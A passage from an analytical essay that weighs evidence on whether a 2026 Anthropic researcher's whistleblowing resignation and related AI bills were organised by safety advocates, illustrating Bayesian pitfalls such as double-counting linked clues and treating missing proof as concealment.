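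Read in full, the post is weak evidence against the existence of a mature publicity plan. If a network had rehearsed a media campaign by June, someone writing about that subject might have known about it, but gabsherm may not have been close to the people involved.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon's own statements about his resignation are hard to reconcile. In a *Wall Street Journal* profile, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he says he decided on his own to leave the industry and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that before leaving he met Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI colleague who now works on AI safety, and that Kokotajlo told him he was right to quit.

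On 9 September Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out". Coxon replied, "Not at all." According to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026), he later gave the *Washington Post* a narrower denial. He said he had not worked with any organisation to promote his announcement before posting it, but acknowledged that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help amplify the post.

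Pirate Wires, a site that covers technology and politics, reported on 24 September that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with Coxon. The site relied on two people with direct knowledge and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview. The firm represents Eliezer Yudkowsky and works with MIRI, which Nate Soares heads. Neither Coxon nor the firm answered the site's requests for comment.

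DEY.'s client list is limited evidence of a prior agenda. Asianet Newsable reports that the firm's clients have also included Timnit Gebru, a critic of the safety movement, and RedState lists the Gates and Ford foundations as well.

The date of the email matters more. RedState says the firm sent it on 9 September, the day after Coxon's post. If so, the email doesn't contradict his statement to the *Washington Post*, which covered only the period before he posted. Asianet Newsable describes an email seeking an interview on 9 September, so the firm may have sent it earlier. If the firm sent it before 8 September, the email would contradict both denials.

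RedState also reports that the firm had booked interviews for Soares in advance, to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If so, someone at the firm knew about the announcement beforehand. That doesn't show that Coxon hired the firm, because he had consulted people in the safety community, and one of them could have told MIRI or the firm.

"Not at all" was therefore misleading at best. RedState is right that Baier asked a broad question, and Coxon, who had recruited ten people to spread his message, should not have given that answer. His answer is a reason to be cautious about his claim that he made the decision alone. But people may exaggerate their independence to make a sincere warning more persuasive, so the denial is only weak evidence of whether he believes AI is dangerous.

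There is better evidence on that point. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still holds OpenAI shares, according to RedState, and accusing that company of recklessness seems unlikely to raise their value. Fortune (2026) reports that two current Anthropic employees publicly confirmed some of what he said. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads Anthropic's alignment science and puts the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade at more than 10%. His agreement supports Coxon's narrower claim that some of the people building AI believe the danger is real, though it doesn't show that they are right.

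Judging by his history, Coxon doesn't look much like someone the movement had planted. He read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and accepted the scholarship in 2022, so his interest in the subject was not new. But he then spent about three years helping to make AI models more capable. According to the *Wall Street Journal* profile, a friend tried and failed to talk him out of that work, and a former colleague considered him a "normal researcher".

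Some critics got basic facts wrong. Townhall said Coxon had spent less than two months at Anthropic, citing a commentator who had tried to date a photograph from a conference in July. Mint said he joined in May, which matches RedState's figure of roughly four months.

Townhall also suggests that warnings like his are marketing for the AI companies. thezvi gives the usual reply, that the companies discourage their staff from giving such warnings. Coxon's resignation fits that reply, but Hubinger spoke while still employed.

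Publicity alone can't explain the post's reach. Fortune (2026) notes that Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew far fewer views. The safety movement already had donors and friendly accounts then, so something else must have changed, and the summer's incidents are the obvious candidate. Obsolete argues that no fake grassroots campaign could produce 100 million views in a day, because if one could, the AI industry would have bought itself a better image. That is a good argument that publicity wasn't the whole cause, but the firm and the group chat could still have helped the post start spreading.

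### Counting linked clues twice

The embargoed interview and the prompt reposts are closely linked, because anyone who arranges for a newspaper to publish at a set time has probably also told friends when to look. Together they are therefore weaker evidence that a network organised Coxon's resignation than two separate pieces would be.

Suppose, again for illustration, that each clue has a probability of 0.8 if a network organised the resignation and 0.4 if Coxon made the decision himself and then arranged publicity. Each clue on its own has a likelihood ratio of 2. An investigator who starts at even odds and multiplies the two ratios gets 4, which implies an 80% probability that a network organised the resignation.

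Now suppose that once Coxon had arranged the interview, the probability of prompt reposts was 0.8 whoever made the decision. The reposts then add no evidence beyond the interview. The combined ratio is (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8) = 2, and the probability is 67%.

Kokotajlo met Coxon beforehand and was one of the three people who promptly reposted him. The meeting largely explains the repost, so the two should count as one piece of evidence. Another of the three, Peter Wildeford, was head of policy at the AI Policy Network, which supported the Kill Switch Act. This connects the resignation to the bill, but a group that campaigns on AI would probably support both anyway.

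### Treating missing proof as proof of concealment

Nobody has published a message in which the advocates plan to deceive the public. If finding such a message would make a plot more likely, then looking and not finding one must make a plot at least slightly less likely. This holds even if, as someone convinced of the plot may argue, professionals would have tried to hide it.

The absence of a leaked message may reduce the probability of a plot only very slightly. Suppose a plot had a 10% chance of producing a leaked message by now, and no such message could exist without a plot. The chance of seeing no message is then 90% if there is a plot and 100% if there isn't, so a 50% probability of a plot should fall to about 47%. A critic can reasonably go on suspecting a plot, but can't cite the lack of evidence as a reason.

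Coxon's silence towards Pirate Wires is similarly ambiguous. He might have refused to comment because he had something to hide, was tired of reporters, or thought the site was hostile.

### Inferring a staged event from managed publicity

Evidence that a firm booked interviews shows that somebody managed the publicity. It is weaker evidence that somebody other than Coxon planned the resignation, because people who resign for their own reasons also hire publicists. It is no evidence that anyone staged the attack on Hugging Face two months earlier.

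Staging the attack would have required people who controlled OpenAI's test environment and were willing to accept the investigations and lawsuits that followed. The draft bill doesn't support the theory that the attack was staged, even though it is dated the last day of the main attack. A bill can easily precede an event by chance, as the base-rate calculation showed, and conspirators who knew about the attack would have had good reason to write a bill that clearly covered it.

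### Documents that would change the verdict

On the present evidence, preparation is the best explanation of the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act may also have been prepared in advance, or it may have been a reaction to the June export order. Coxon's resignation seems to have been his own decision, with publicity that he and others arranged and he later played down. The letter could be a quick reaction or an older project. None of this evidence favours invention over preparation.

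| Document | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The first version of the Kill Switch Act | A version from before 12 June would mean that the export order did not prompt the bill |
| Correspondence between the sponsors and the groups that endorsed the bill | Whether any of those groups supplied the text |
| Early drafts of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter | A draft from before 16 July would favour preparation, and a first draft from after 21 July would favour reaction |
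| DEY.'s contract, bookings and invoices | When the firm began working with Coxon, and who paid |
| Coxon's messages to Kokotajlo, the group chat and the *Wall Street Journal* | Whether he decided to resign before others suggested it |
| Drafts of Amodei's essay, and Anthropic's internal messages about it | Whether he began writing before Coxon resigned, and whether staff discussed the effect on competitors |
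| Advocates' private messages about the danger | Whether they believed their own warnings |

Only the last of these could give much support to the invention account, and it may be the hardest to obtain. thezvi describes a private lawsuit against OpenAI, a subpoena from California's attorney general and a Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. All three concern the companies, so the companies' private papers are likely to become public well before the advocates' do.
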